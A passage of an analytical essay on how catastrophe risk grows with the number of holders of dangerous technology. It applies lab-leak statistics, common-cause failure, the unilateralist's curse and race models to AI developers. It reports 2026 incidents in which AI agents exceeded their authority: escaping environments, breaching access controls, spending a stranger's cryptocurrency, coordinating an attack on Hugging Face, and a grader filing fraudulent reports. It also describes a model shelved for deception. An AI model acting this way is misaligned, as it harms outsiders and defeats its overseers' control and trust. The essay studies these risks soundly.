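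If the chance of starting a pandemic were 0.1 per cent per laboratory-year, 20 laboratories working for ten years would have an 18 per cent chance of causing at least one (1 − 0.999^200). At 0.01 per cent, the chance would be 2 per cent. Lipsitch and Inglesby gave a range of 2 million to 1.4 billion deaths, although the infection and fatality rates they listed give between 17 million and 1.6 billion. Only the top of either range passes Bostrom's threshold for a catastrophe, so few of these pandemics would count as one.

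Ron Fouchier, whose laboratory in Rotterdam had done some of the most disputed influenza experiments, objected that historical averages don't reflect the precautions a particular laboratory takes. In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), he started from a rate of less than one infection per 70,000 person-years, because none of the infections in the American data involved a virus. He divided that by ten for better equipment and training, a figure he admitted was an assumption, and reduced it again for vaccination and antiviral drugs. For the ten people with access to his laboratory, he estimated less than one infection every million years. After allowing for quarantine and other measures, he expected an infection to spread to somebody else less than once in 33 billion years.

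Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, called the factor of ten arbitrary. They also pointed out that a record of no infections doesn't prove that the rate is near zero. By the rule of three, no virus infections in 2,044 laboratory-years is compatible with a rate of up to 0.15 per cent per laboratory-year, not much below their own figure of 0.2 per cent. Airtight cabinets and vaccinated staff also don't protect people in another building if dangerous material is sent there by mistake. In three then-recent accidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, staff had moved such material out of a secure laboratory because they believed it was harmless.

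Fouchier was surely right that a careful laboratory is safer than the average one. But his figure of 33 billion years isn't believable, because it would hold only if nobody ever took the wrong tube out of the laboratory.

*Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time* (Klotz, 2015) applied the many-holders formula to the whole field instead of one laboratory. The table gives the chance that at least one infection escapes into the community within ten years.

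| Yearly chance per laboratory | Where it comes from | 1 laboratory | 30 laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | Past American infections | 2% | 45% |
| 0.02% | Klotz's guess for a laboratory with rigorous safety practices | 0.2% | 6% |
| 0.0001% | Fouchier's estimate for his own | 0.001% | 0.03% |

In *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's calculation of risk and elapsed time"* (2015), Fouchier answered that Klotz had given no scientific basis for adjusting past rates to allow for safety measures, which he called the key challenge. Nobody has really met that challenge since. The consultants who assessed the risk for the US government could estimate only relative risk, because the data for absolute risk didn't exist. Two of them, Ritterson and Casagrande, wrote in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* (2017) that the United States did not even seem to know how many high-containment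 laboratories it had.

*Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* (Cohen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) contains a more recent use of the method. It cites an estimate by Klotz that 14 laboratories, each with a 0.3 per cent yearly chance of a release, had a 15.8 per cent chance of at least one release in five years. (A rate of 0.3 per cent would give 19 per cent, so he presumably used a rate nearer 0.25.) The number of laboratories worldwide at the second-highest safety level is unknown, but the paper puts it at thousands or more.

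### What an AI accident rate would count

Using this method for AI would require a count of accidents, a measure of the activity that produced them, and an estimate of the chance that such an accident becomes a catastrophe.

An accident rate for AI developers might count the times an agent gets out of its test environment or does something to an outsider that its operator never authorised. The rate could be calculated per developer-year, by analogy with laboratory-years, but one developer may run a few hundred agents while another runs millions. Agent-hours or completed tasks would be a better measure, but developers don't routinely publish either. They also have no common definition of an accident, so one company may record an incident where another would record a failed test.

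Even good records would go out of date quickly, because a developer's agents can gain new abilities within months, while a laboratory's freezers and cabinets change little from year to year. There are also no data on how often an escaped agent causes a catastrophe, since none has come close to causing one. Biologists could at least use past influenza pandemics to estimate the equivalent risk from an escaped pathogen.

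### Separate errors and shared ones

Laboratories mostly have accidents one at a time. AI deployers may not, because thousands of them can run the same model.

In reliability engineering, a common-cause failure occurs when one cause disables several parts together. According to *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022), this requires a cause and a coupling factor, such as a shared design, that exposes several parts to that cause. Engineers usually measure it with the beta factor, β, the fraction of a part's failures that come from events that hit the whole group. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) gives typical values of 1 to 10 per cent for well-designed backup equipment, and higher values for parts that share their design, surroundings or maintenance.

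Engineers mostly use the beta factor for safeguards that back each other up, where shared causes of failure are very dangerous. Suppose a developer has three safeguards, each of which fails 1 per cent of the time. If they fail independently, all three fail together one time in a million. If β is 5 per cent, they fail together about one time in 2,000, 500 times as often. Fouchier's figure of 33 billion years came from multiplying failure probabilities as if the safeguards were independent, but a tube carried out by mistake gets past nearly all of them at once. Making the safeguards different from each other helps, but *Modelling common cause failures of large digital I&C systems* (2014) cautions that diversity never removes shared failures completely.

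Between holders, the effect on the number of accidents goes the other way. Let λ be the rate at which one holder has accidents. Shared events happen at a rate of βλ, however many holders there are. Each holder also has its own accidents at a rate of (1 − β)λ. With N holders, the total rate of events is therefore

βλ + N(1 − β)λ

The table gives this total as a multiple of λ.

| Share of accidents with a common cause (β) | 5 developers | 10,000 deployers |
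|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 10,000 |
| 5% | 4.8 | 9,500 |
| 50% | 3 | 5,000 |
| 99% | 1.04 | 101 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

When deployers' accidents share a common cause, the total number of separate events in a large group barely falls unless almost every accident is shared. Even if 99 per cent of accidents have a common cause, 10,000 deployers have about a hundred times as many events as one. The argument that more holders means more risk therefore still holds when many accidents are shared, provided that a single holder's accident is enough for a catastrophe.

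The argument that more deployers make a catastrophe more likely is weaker if a catastrophe requires thousands of them to fail together. Suppose 10,000 companies use the same model, each has an accident once in a thousand years, and β, the share of each company's accidents that hit all the companies at once, is 5 per cent. Between nine and ten isolated accidents, assumed to be minor, will happen each year, and a simultaneous failure will happen about once in 20,000 years. Adding another 10,000 companies would double the number of isolated accidents and make the simultaneous failure twice as large, but no more frequent.

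Deployers whose models share a flaw do not necessarily fail at the same time. If a model behaves badly only in a rare situation, and each deployer meets that situation on a different day, the developer has a chance to fix the flaw after the first few accidents. The developer has no such chance when a faulty update goes to every customer overnight.

Developers who train different models may still have similar accidents if they use similar methods. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, reports that agents at both OpenAI and Anthropic got onto the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies. The similarity might be a coincidence, but both companies train agents to persist with difficult tasks. If that training is part of the cause, other developers who do the same should expect similar incidents.

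### The least careful developer

The formula gives every holder the same λ, but as with Sotos's billionaires, one dangerous holder can account for most of the total risk. If 29 laboratories were as safe as Fouchier believed his to be, and one had the average American infection rate, that one would account for about 99 per cent of the expected infections. Selgelid (2016), in *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis for the US government, similarly argued that even if Fouchier was right about his own work, the same research might spread to less careful laboratories.

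The latest broad comparison of AI developers is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using a scale on which 4.0 is an A. Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. The three lowest scorers, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, all failed, with Mistral last at 0.33. No company scored above a D+ for existential safety.

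Nobody knows how these grades relate to accident rates, so the next table shows each group's share of the total under two invented assumptions: that losing one full grade point doubles a developer's accident rate, or that it multiplies the rate by ten.

| Developers | Scores | Share if a point doubles the rate | Share if a point multiplies it by ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | 2.01 to 2.66 | 14% | 1% |
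| Meta, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 to 1.32 | 35% | 23% |
| xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral | 0.33 to 0.65 | 51% | 76% |

Under the steeper assumption, making the top three developers perfectly safe would reduce the total by about 1 per cent.

This calculation shouldn't be taken too literally, because the index partly grades what companies publish, so a careful but secretive developer would score badly. The calculation also ignores how much each company's agents do and how capable they are. The leaders run very large numbers of agents on the strongest models, and an accident with a weaker model may not be able to cause a catastrophe. If so, a careless developer several months behind the frontier would add nothing to the total until its models reached the dangerous level, but could then quickly become the largest contributor.

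Some evidence about the models themselves is consistent with the grades. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports large differences in how leading models behave as autonomous agents, with open-weight models doing worst. The standard set by the leaders is also changing. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases making them conditional on what competitors do.

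### OpenAI's incidents in 2026

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its AI systems did things nobody had authorised. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that the earliest dated from January and the latest from 6 October, and that most happened in May or June. One agent got round the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of data about hospital beds. Another found someone else's cryptocurrency wallet and spent money from it to finish a task. Both agents questioned in their written reasoning whether they should take these actions before going ahead.

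The best-known case is the break-in at Hugging Face in July. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that an OpenAI agent had breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June. The Australian government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

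In September a research model gained limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company says it now trains frontier models without live internet access and can halt a job's output within 35 seconds. On 6 October, five days after the pause ended, a model that OpenAI used to grade other models tried to submit fraudulent reports about what it had found.

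These count as accidents here because the holder didn't intend them, even if the agents worked hard to cause them. The accident rate depends on how many risky tasks the 19 cases came from. It would be about one in 5,000 if there were 100,000 such tasks, and about one in 50 million if there were a billion. The count also depends on how hard people looked. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes the six cases published in September as the first under a new disclosure framework. A cluster in May and June could mean that the agents were worse then, or that investigators had searched those months more thoroughly. A company that publishes its accidents will also look more dangerous than one that doesn't.

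It is also unclear how to count accidents. The 700 agents at Hugging Face were coordinating, so it makes more sense to count them as one accident with a common cause than as 700 accidents, which would outweigh everything else on the list.

Even without a denominator, the cases show that containment can fail repeatedly at a developer ranked second out of nine in the index. Any estimate that assumes a frontier developer's agents practically never escape is therefore wrong. None of the cases came anywhere near a catastrophe, so they provide very little evidence about the chance that an escape would lead to one.

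The delays in discovering these cases are more worrying than the number of cases. In October, OpenAI added four cases from June, three of which it had not known about until August or September. The delay did little harm when a dataset was stolen, but a self-propagating harm that doubled every week would grow a thousandfold in ten weeks.

### Learning from near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't. The most hopeful reply to the argument about accidents is that more holders have more near misses between them, and if everyone learns from all of these, each holder becomes safer as the number of holders grows.

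Aviation is the standard example of incident reporting across an industry. In 1974 an airliner crashed on its way into Dulles airport near Washington, killing 92 people. Weeks earlier, a United Airlines flight had narrowly escaped an accident with the same cause. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning hadn't reached other airlines. Afterwards the US aviation authority set up a system for reporting mistakes without blame. Ritterson and Casagrande note that by 2017 the accident rate had fallen to about a third of its early-1970s level, though better aircraft also contributed.

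Cutting the risk per holder to one third in a little over 40 years is impressive, but that pace would be much too slow for AI. It offsets growth in the number of holders only if that number takes at least 25 to 30 years to double, and the number of AI holders could double far faster.

The same problem appears if safety improves with experience instead of time. Suppose each doubling of the world's total holder-years cuts the accident rate per holder by 20 per cent. After ten doublings, the rate would fall to 11 per cent of its original level. But if the number of holders had grown at the same pace, there would be 1,024 times as many holders and about 110 times as many accidents a year. With that growth, yearly accidents would not rise only if each doubling of experience at least halved the rate.

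Software developers might manage that for a while, since they can change a model or a test environment in days. Forlini reports that after the incidents OpenAI strengthened its security, improved its graders and extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluation traffic. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio suspects that automated graders had been rewarding agents for undetected cheating. If he's right, every developer who uses such graders could learn from OpenAI's experience without repeating it.

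For this to work, people have to notice near misses and report them, and laboratories have often failed to do so. Ritterson and Casagrande found that institutions were reluctant to share incidents because they feared publicity and worried that reporting too many would make them look unsafe. Holders also have to act on what they learn. In simulations by Cohen and colleagues, one infected laboratory worker caused an outbreak of at least 50 cases 42 per cent of the time, and testing staff once a week cut that risk by 29 to 52 per cent. Routine testing still isn't standard, partly because managers think their existing precautions are enough.

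Learning from accidents can reduce their number only so far, because some holders ignore the lessons. If a tenth of holders learn nothing and the rest become perfectly safe, the expected number of accidents falls by 90 per cent. If the number of holders then grows tenfold and the same share ignore the lessons, the expected number of accidents returns to its original level.

American officials are trying to make incident reporting and outside checks less voluntary. In October the White House's Super Intelligence Force assigned an official to set up ways to report incidents, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). It has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

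Those measures suit a world where a few companies run the dangerous models. A company that finds a flaw in a model it hosts can correct it for all its users at once. When the weights are public, the developer can release a corrected version, but it can't make anyone stop running the old one.

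## Misjudgement and racing among well-meaning developers

Better containment and incident reporting do little to stop a developer who mistakes a dangerous model for a safe one and chooses to release it.

### The most optimistic developer decides

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, model the unilateralist's curse mathematically. In their model, several agents can each take some action alone, and each wants to take it only if it would be good for the world. No agent knows the action's true value, so each estimates it with an independent random error and acts if the estimate is above zero.

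Suppose the true value is −1, so nobody should act, and the errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. An agent wrongly goes ahead if its error is above +1, which happens 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one of N agents goes ahead is 1 − 0.84^N, which is the many-holders formula with the chance of a misjudgement in place of p. It comes to 58 per cent for five agents and 82 per cent for ten, even though none of them is reckless or biased. As the group grows, the average of their estimates gets more accurate, but the outcome depends on the highest estimate, which gets further from the truth.

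| True value of the action | 1 agent | 5 agents | 10 agents | 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 16% | 58% | 82% | Practically 100% |
| −2 | 2% | 11% | 21% | 90% |
| −3 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.3% | 13% |

Agents will rarely take the worst actions if their errors in estimating an action's value stay the same size as the harm grows. With catastrophes, the errors probably grow too. Suppose releasing a model would bring benefits worth 1 and carry a one in 1,000 chance of harm worth 3,000, for an expected value of −2. Nobody can estimate such small probabilities to within a factor of ten, so a developer might put the chance at one in 10,000, calculate an expected value of +0.7, and release the model.

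Assuming that developers' errors are independent overstates the curse, because developers read the same research and run similar tests. If the correlation between any two developers' errors is 0.5, the chance that at least one goes ahead falls from 58 to 41 per cent for five developers, and from 82 to 54 per cent for ten. The chance still rises with the number of developers, but more slowly.

Bostrom and colleagues give two examples from nuclear physics. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and all four kept it secret. Then the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it, because they thought undermining nuclear secrecy was worth the risk of helping more countries build the bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium could produce an enormous explosion,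 and at first vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he told colleagues in case Germany was working on a bomb, and so started the British bomb project. He later decided he had overestimated the German threat, but by then he couldn't take the information back.

Publishing a model's weights cannot be undone, whereas a company that is training a risky system can usually stop. The number of potential publishers, N, also grows as more developers reach a dangerous capability and face the same choice. N should therefore include everyone who will be able to publish the capability before society can cope with it, not just the few who could publish it today.

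### When to defer to the group

Developers could reduce this risk by sharing what they know before anyone acts. If five agents pooled their estimates and acted on the average, they would wrongly go ahead with an action worth −1 only about 1 per cent of the time. With a majority vote, the figure would be 3 per cent. But people often still disagree after sharing everything, and in some cases the information is itself dangerous.

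An agent can also correct for the curse on its own. Auction bidders face a similar problem, the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder has probably overestimated what the item is worth. A sensible bidder asks what the item would be worth if everybody else had bid less, and lowers the bid to match. Similarly, a developer can ask how good a release would look if every other developer had decided against it. Bostrom and colleagues worked out the best threshold for a case in which true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1. An agent should act only if its estimate is above a threshold of 0.54 when one other agent could act, or 1 when three others could.

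With four agents, raising the threshold for acting from 0 to 1 cuts the chance that at least one of them takes an action worth −1 from 50 per cent to 9 per cent. An action worth +1 still goes ahead 94 per cent of the time, because only one of the four has to be convinced.

The LessWrong post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that the curse doesn't afflict all agents, because rational ones can correct for it. That is right, but to make the correction a developer must know roughly how many others could act and how wrong they tend to be. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that real people can usually do this calculation. They suggest simpler norms, such as following existing laws and institutions, holding a vote, or acting only if a vote would probably go in favour. Their example of an agreed procedure is the 1970s halt to some genetic experiments, the one Rees doubted scientists could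 repeat. It lasted until a conference at Asilomar, California, agreed on safety guidelines in February 1975.

It isn't obvious who should vote. People who think frontier AI is too dangerous to build don't start companies to build it, so a vote among those able to build it would lean towards going ahead.

A vote also depends on compliance, and the same rate of compliance gives less protection in a larger group. If nine out of ten developers respect the vote and one acts on its own judgement, the chance of a wrong decision is about 16 per cent, compared with 82 per cent if all ten act on their own judgement. If nine out of ten of 10,000 holders respect it, the remaining thousand will almost certainly include someone who goes ahead. Such norms could therefore work for the few companies at the frontier, but not for everyone who can run an open-weight model.

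Deferring to the group can also block good actions. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was. Most others with access presumably thought he shouldn't, so a vote among them would have kept the papers secret. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history might not have gone better if people had always followed their principle, since mavericks have been responsible for a lot of progress. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues against them mainly on this ground.

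They reply that people may remember the successes of mavericks better than the failures, and that the curse may have partly offset excessive deference in past societies. A better reply for this purpose is that the historical record consists of actions the world survived. Unilateral leaks and inventions have often turned out well, but that has little bearing on actions that might kill a billion people. The case for deferring to the group is strongest when a mistake would be irreversible and waiting would do little harm, and weakest when the group has a shared reason to be wrong. For example, an employee who wants to reveal a safety problem at an AI company shouldn't give much weight to the views of colleagues whose shares would fall in value.

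### The race model

The agents in the unilateralist's curse care only about the common good. Real developers also care who builds powerful AI first, and *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how that affects the precautions they take.

In the model, n teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

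A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Cutting safety by a tiny amount, ε, increases a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. The cut also makes a disaster more likely by ε, but only if the team wins, which has a probability of 1/n. At the equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing its own safety, the benefit and the cost are equal:

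se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

If the formula gives a value above 1, the teams choose complete safety. Teams become less careful as n grows, because a team with more rivals gains as much as before from cutting corners but is less likely to be the one that causes the disaster by doing so.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table uses their formulas with e = 1 and μ = 2. At these values, the gap in capability between the best and worst possible teams counts twice as much as the gap between full precautions and none.

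| Chance of disaster | 2 teams | 5 teams | 10 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability is known | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| Each team knows its own | 33% | 67% | 82% |
| Every team knows everyone's | 42% | 67% | 82% |

In the model, the risk is always lowest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. Knowledge raises the risk because a team that knows it is weak has to take risks to have any chance of winning, and a leader who can see a close rival has to take risks to stay ahead. Whether it's safer for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on enmity. With five teams, e = 0.5 and μ = 1, the risk is 72 per cent if they know only their own and 67 per cent if they know everyone's.

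More teams usually mean more danger, but adding a few can reduce it if teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from 3 per cent to 1.3 per cent, but with ten teams the same formula gives 17 per cent.

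### When p depends on N

Multiplying N by p assumes that a new holder leaves everyone else as careful as before. In a race, a new competitor can make all the others less careful. Suppose five developers each have a 0.1 per cent chance (p) of causing a catastrophe each year, for a total risk of about 0.5 per cent. If five more join and nobody changes their behaviour, the total is about 1 per cent. If the extra competition also doubles everyone's p, the total is about 2 per cent.

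This effect applies to the few developers who compete at the frontier. The thousands of organisations that run someone else's open-weight model aren't competing to build anything first, so adding more of them gives the others little reason to cut corners.

The two models also imply opposite responses to a new rival. A developer that cares only about the common good should become more cautious, because it is now more likely that whoever acts has made a mistake, while one that wants to win should become less cautious. The difference depends on e, since at e = 0 every team in the race chooses complete safety, however many there are. Good intentions don't guarantee a low e, because a developer that believes its rivals would use powerful AI badly has a high e for moral reasons and will race as hard as one that only wants money.

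The race model assumes a single race with one winner, whereas leading AI companies overtake each other every few months, so a company that falls behind loses much less than it would in the model. The model also assumes that precautions only slow a team down, but they can also improve the product, since an AI system that deceives its users is a worse product.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI acted more carefully in September 2026 than one would expect from the race model. On 28 September, it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Astra was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions. People had expected it to be much better at working without human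 help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*), so OpenAI gave up something valuable.

Scrapping Astra 6.1 also hurt OpenAI immediately. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, reports that users promised to switch to Anthropic's models, and that the news came a day before OpenAI's annual developer event. A company in an all-or-nothing race with close rivals wouldn't do this, but one that expected to lose only a few weeks might, particularly after months of embarrassing incidents with its agents. OpenAI kept the underlying base model and said it would build later versions on it, so it preserved most of its investment.

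One shelved model is also selective evidence, because the public doesn't see the close decisions that ended in release. Jackson points out that on the same day, the UK's AI Security Institute reported on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released. In simulations, the model carried out unauthorised attacks at a higher rate than OpenAI's earlier models.

Jackson mainly objects that no private company should be making this decision, since its competitors may not be as careful. The unilateralist's curse supports his point. If ten developers could each release a model with a true value of −1, and one of them reliably refuses, the chance that at least one developer releases it falls only from 82 to 79 per cent.

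### The proposal for shared limits

Two months later, on 30 November, OpenAI proposed that developers hold back together. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits would loosen over time, and developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports their argument that without shared rules, cautious companies would fall behind. Altman and Brockman said that OpenAI's own pause in September had come "at a real competitive cost".

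This is the problem in the race model, and Armstrong and colleagues had suggested the same kind of solution, an agreement to be safer than the equilibrium. But making a proposal is much weaker evidence of good conduct than shelving a model. Every team in the race would prefer that all of them slow down, and a team gives up nothing by asking for that until a limit constrains it. According to Constantin, the post did not say what the first limit would be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, the Canadian education researcher Downes (2026) read the post as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

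OpenAI did suggest perplexity as a yardstick. Perplexity, or equivalently pretraining loss, measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so a lower score is better. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had published the company's own scores a few days earlier. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he acknowledged that this "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" but thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify it. In the race model such openness can be dangerous, but the table shows almost no difference between private and public knowledge when there are five or more teams. The race model also leaves out the main reason to publish scores, which is that nobody can check compliance with a limit if the scores are secret.

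Anthropic replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to collaborate, but argued that loss alone would make a poor limit because it leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models practise tasks and receive rewards. The Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026) gives his best example. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, even though it scored only 137 on a combined measure of capability and o3 scored 149.

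Kaplan also thought that developers could easily make their loss look worse without weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) had made the same objection two days earlier in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. They said that an extremely capable model could do without the letter Z. Such a model would presumably predict ordinary text badly. Larsen, Lifland and Westover still thought a perplexity limit would be better than nothing, and useful alongside other measures.

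Kaplan's most serious objection is that a limit on the first stage would push companies to put more effort into the second, where he thinks the risk of teaching a model bad behaviour is greater. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents. In terms of the race model, the companies would agree to be safer in one way and compete by being less safe in another. He wants developers to also track how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, similarly plans to watch how much of the work of building new models is done by AI, and whether people are getting better at monitoring it.

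Even with a good yardstick, the unilateralist's curse can work against an agreement, because any developer at the frontier can undermine a limit by refusing it. Bostrom and colleagues show that the same problem arises when any one party can block a beneficial action. If a limit has a true value of +1 and five developers judge it independently, with the same errors as before, there is a 58 per cent chance that at least one will wrongly reject it. A refusal matters most if it comes from one of the leaders. A developer six months behind can't break the limit until its models reach it, so the others would have about six months to persuade it or to get governments to make the limit binding.

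## Whether defence keeps up with the number of attackers

If developers can't agree on limits and dangerous capabilities spread, the world will depend on its defences. Optimists point out that defenders get AI too, and that there are far more defenders than attackers. An AI model that can find a flaw in a program can also help repair it, and biologists can use AI to design vaccines.

This objection is easiest to make about computers. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) lists the greater number of defenders among nine advantages of defence. Nearly everyone with a computer needs to protect it, while few people attack other people's computers. When one defender discovers a new kind of attack, security companies can quickly send everyone else a way to recognise it. Attackers have less reason to share what they know, because defenders read the same forums.

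Additional defenders don't protect anyone else unless they share what they learn. Attackers can usually choose whom to attack, so a company that leaves its systems open is still exposed, however many other companies are well defended.

### How much better defence has to get

Suppose N attackers each make one attempt a year, and a share q of the attempts succeeds. Like p, q has to fall in proportion to 1/N just to keep the expected number of successes a year, Nq, constant. If the number of attackers rises a thousandfold, q has to fall to a thousandth of what it was.

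A single barrier would rarely improve enough to offset a large rise in the number of attackers, but several layers of defence might. Suppose the layers are independent and each lets through one attack in ten. Three layers together let through one in 1,000, so adding three would offset a thousandfold rise in attackers, and adding six would offset a millionfold rise. If every layer costs about the same, spending on defence can grow far more slowly than the number of attackers.

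Adding layers of defence stops working if the layers share a weakness. Suppose one attack in 10,000 exploits that weakness and so gets past all the layers, however many there are.

| Attacks per year | Layers | Successes if layers are independent | Successes with the shared weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6 | 1 | 101 |

With a million attacks, a hundred extra layers would barely change the last figure. Defenders would instead have to make the shared weakness a hundred times rarer. A few exceptionally capable attackers have the same effect as a shared weakness. If one attacker in 10,000 could get past every layer, the numbers in the table would be the same.

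Shared weaknesses are common in software. Lohn describes developers who copy the same faulty code into many products, and components such as Log4j that much of the internet depends on. AI could add another shared weakness if a company's firewall, virus scanner and email filter all ran on one model, because a trick that worked on the model might get past all three. AI could also reduce shared weaknesses, since developers can tell it to vary its designs, whereas human programmers tend to copy and paste.

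In biology, seemingly separate layers of defence often all depend on detection. Testing, isolating patients and developing a vaccine cannot start until somebody notices the disease.

### When both sides invest more

The offense-defense balance is how much a defender must spend to offset a given amount of spending by an attacker. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) shows that this balance can change just because both sides spend more, although people often treat it as a fixed property of a technology. The paper also shows that in some kinds of conflict, the extra spending helps attackers at first and defenders later.

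The paper's simplest example is a race to find flaws in software. Suppose a program has F flaws. The attacker finds A of them at random, and the defender independently finds and fixes D. The chance that the defender missed any particular flaw is 1 − D/F, so the attacker can expect to have A(1 − D/F) usable flaws. The table shows the result when the program has 100 flaws and both sides find the same number.

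| Flaws each side finds | Usable flaws the attacker can expect |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 25 | 19 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 75 | 19 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

When both sides find few flaws, they mostly find different ones, so the attacker can use almost everything it discovers. Once the defender has found most of the flaws, few are left for the attacker to use. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this to defending a border. France had not extended the fortifications of the Maginot Line along its border with Belgium, partly because of the cost, and in 1940 the German army went round them. If both countries had been able to spend twice as much, France might have closed the gap.

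In the model, if a thousand attackers each find a random 1 per cent of the flaws, together they find almost all of them. Another thousand would find almost nothing new, which is encouraging, although they could use the same flaws against more victims. At that point, the important thing is how many flaws the defenders have left unfixed.

The defender's chances also depend on whether the two sides find the same flaws. Lohn imagines a strong defender who has dealt with a million weaknesses and a weak attacker who knows only a thousand. If both draw at random from a large pool, the attacker still has a good chance of finding one that the defender missed. If the defender has fixed 99.9 per cent of all flaws, an attacker who knows a thousand random ones has a 63 per cent chance that at least one still works. But if the defender's stronger AI finds every flaw that the attacker's weaker one finds,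 the attacker has none left to use. Garfinkel and Dafoe likewise found that more overlap between discoveries favours the defender. Overlap may help defenders against people who use open-weight models, because those models trail the best closed ones by some months and may mostly find flaws that defenders already know about.

The model assumes that nobody adds new flaws and that every flaw the defender finds gets fixed. Its result might not hold without these assumptions, and AI now writes a great deal of new code, which can contain new flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought defence would clearly win in the long run only if defenders could find most of their flaws faster than new ones appeared.

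Some defences never reach the stage at which more spending favours them. In the missile defence model that Garfinkel and Dafoe use, an attacker fires A missiles, the defender fires D interceptors, and each interceptor has a probability P of destroying its target. The expected number of missiles that get through is

A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

If P, the chance that one interceptor destroys its missile, is 50 per cent and the defender fires two interceptors at each missile, an average of 2.5 out of 10 missiles get through. With a hundred times as many missiles and interceptors, 250 out of 1,000 get through. To keep the average at 2.5, the defender would need between eight and nine interceptors per missile, or about 8,600 in total, which is 430 times the original 20.

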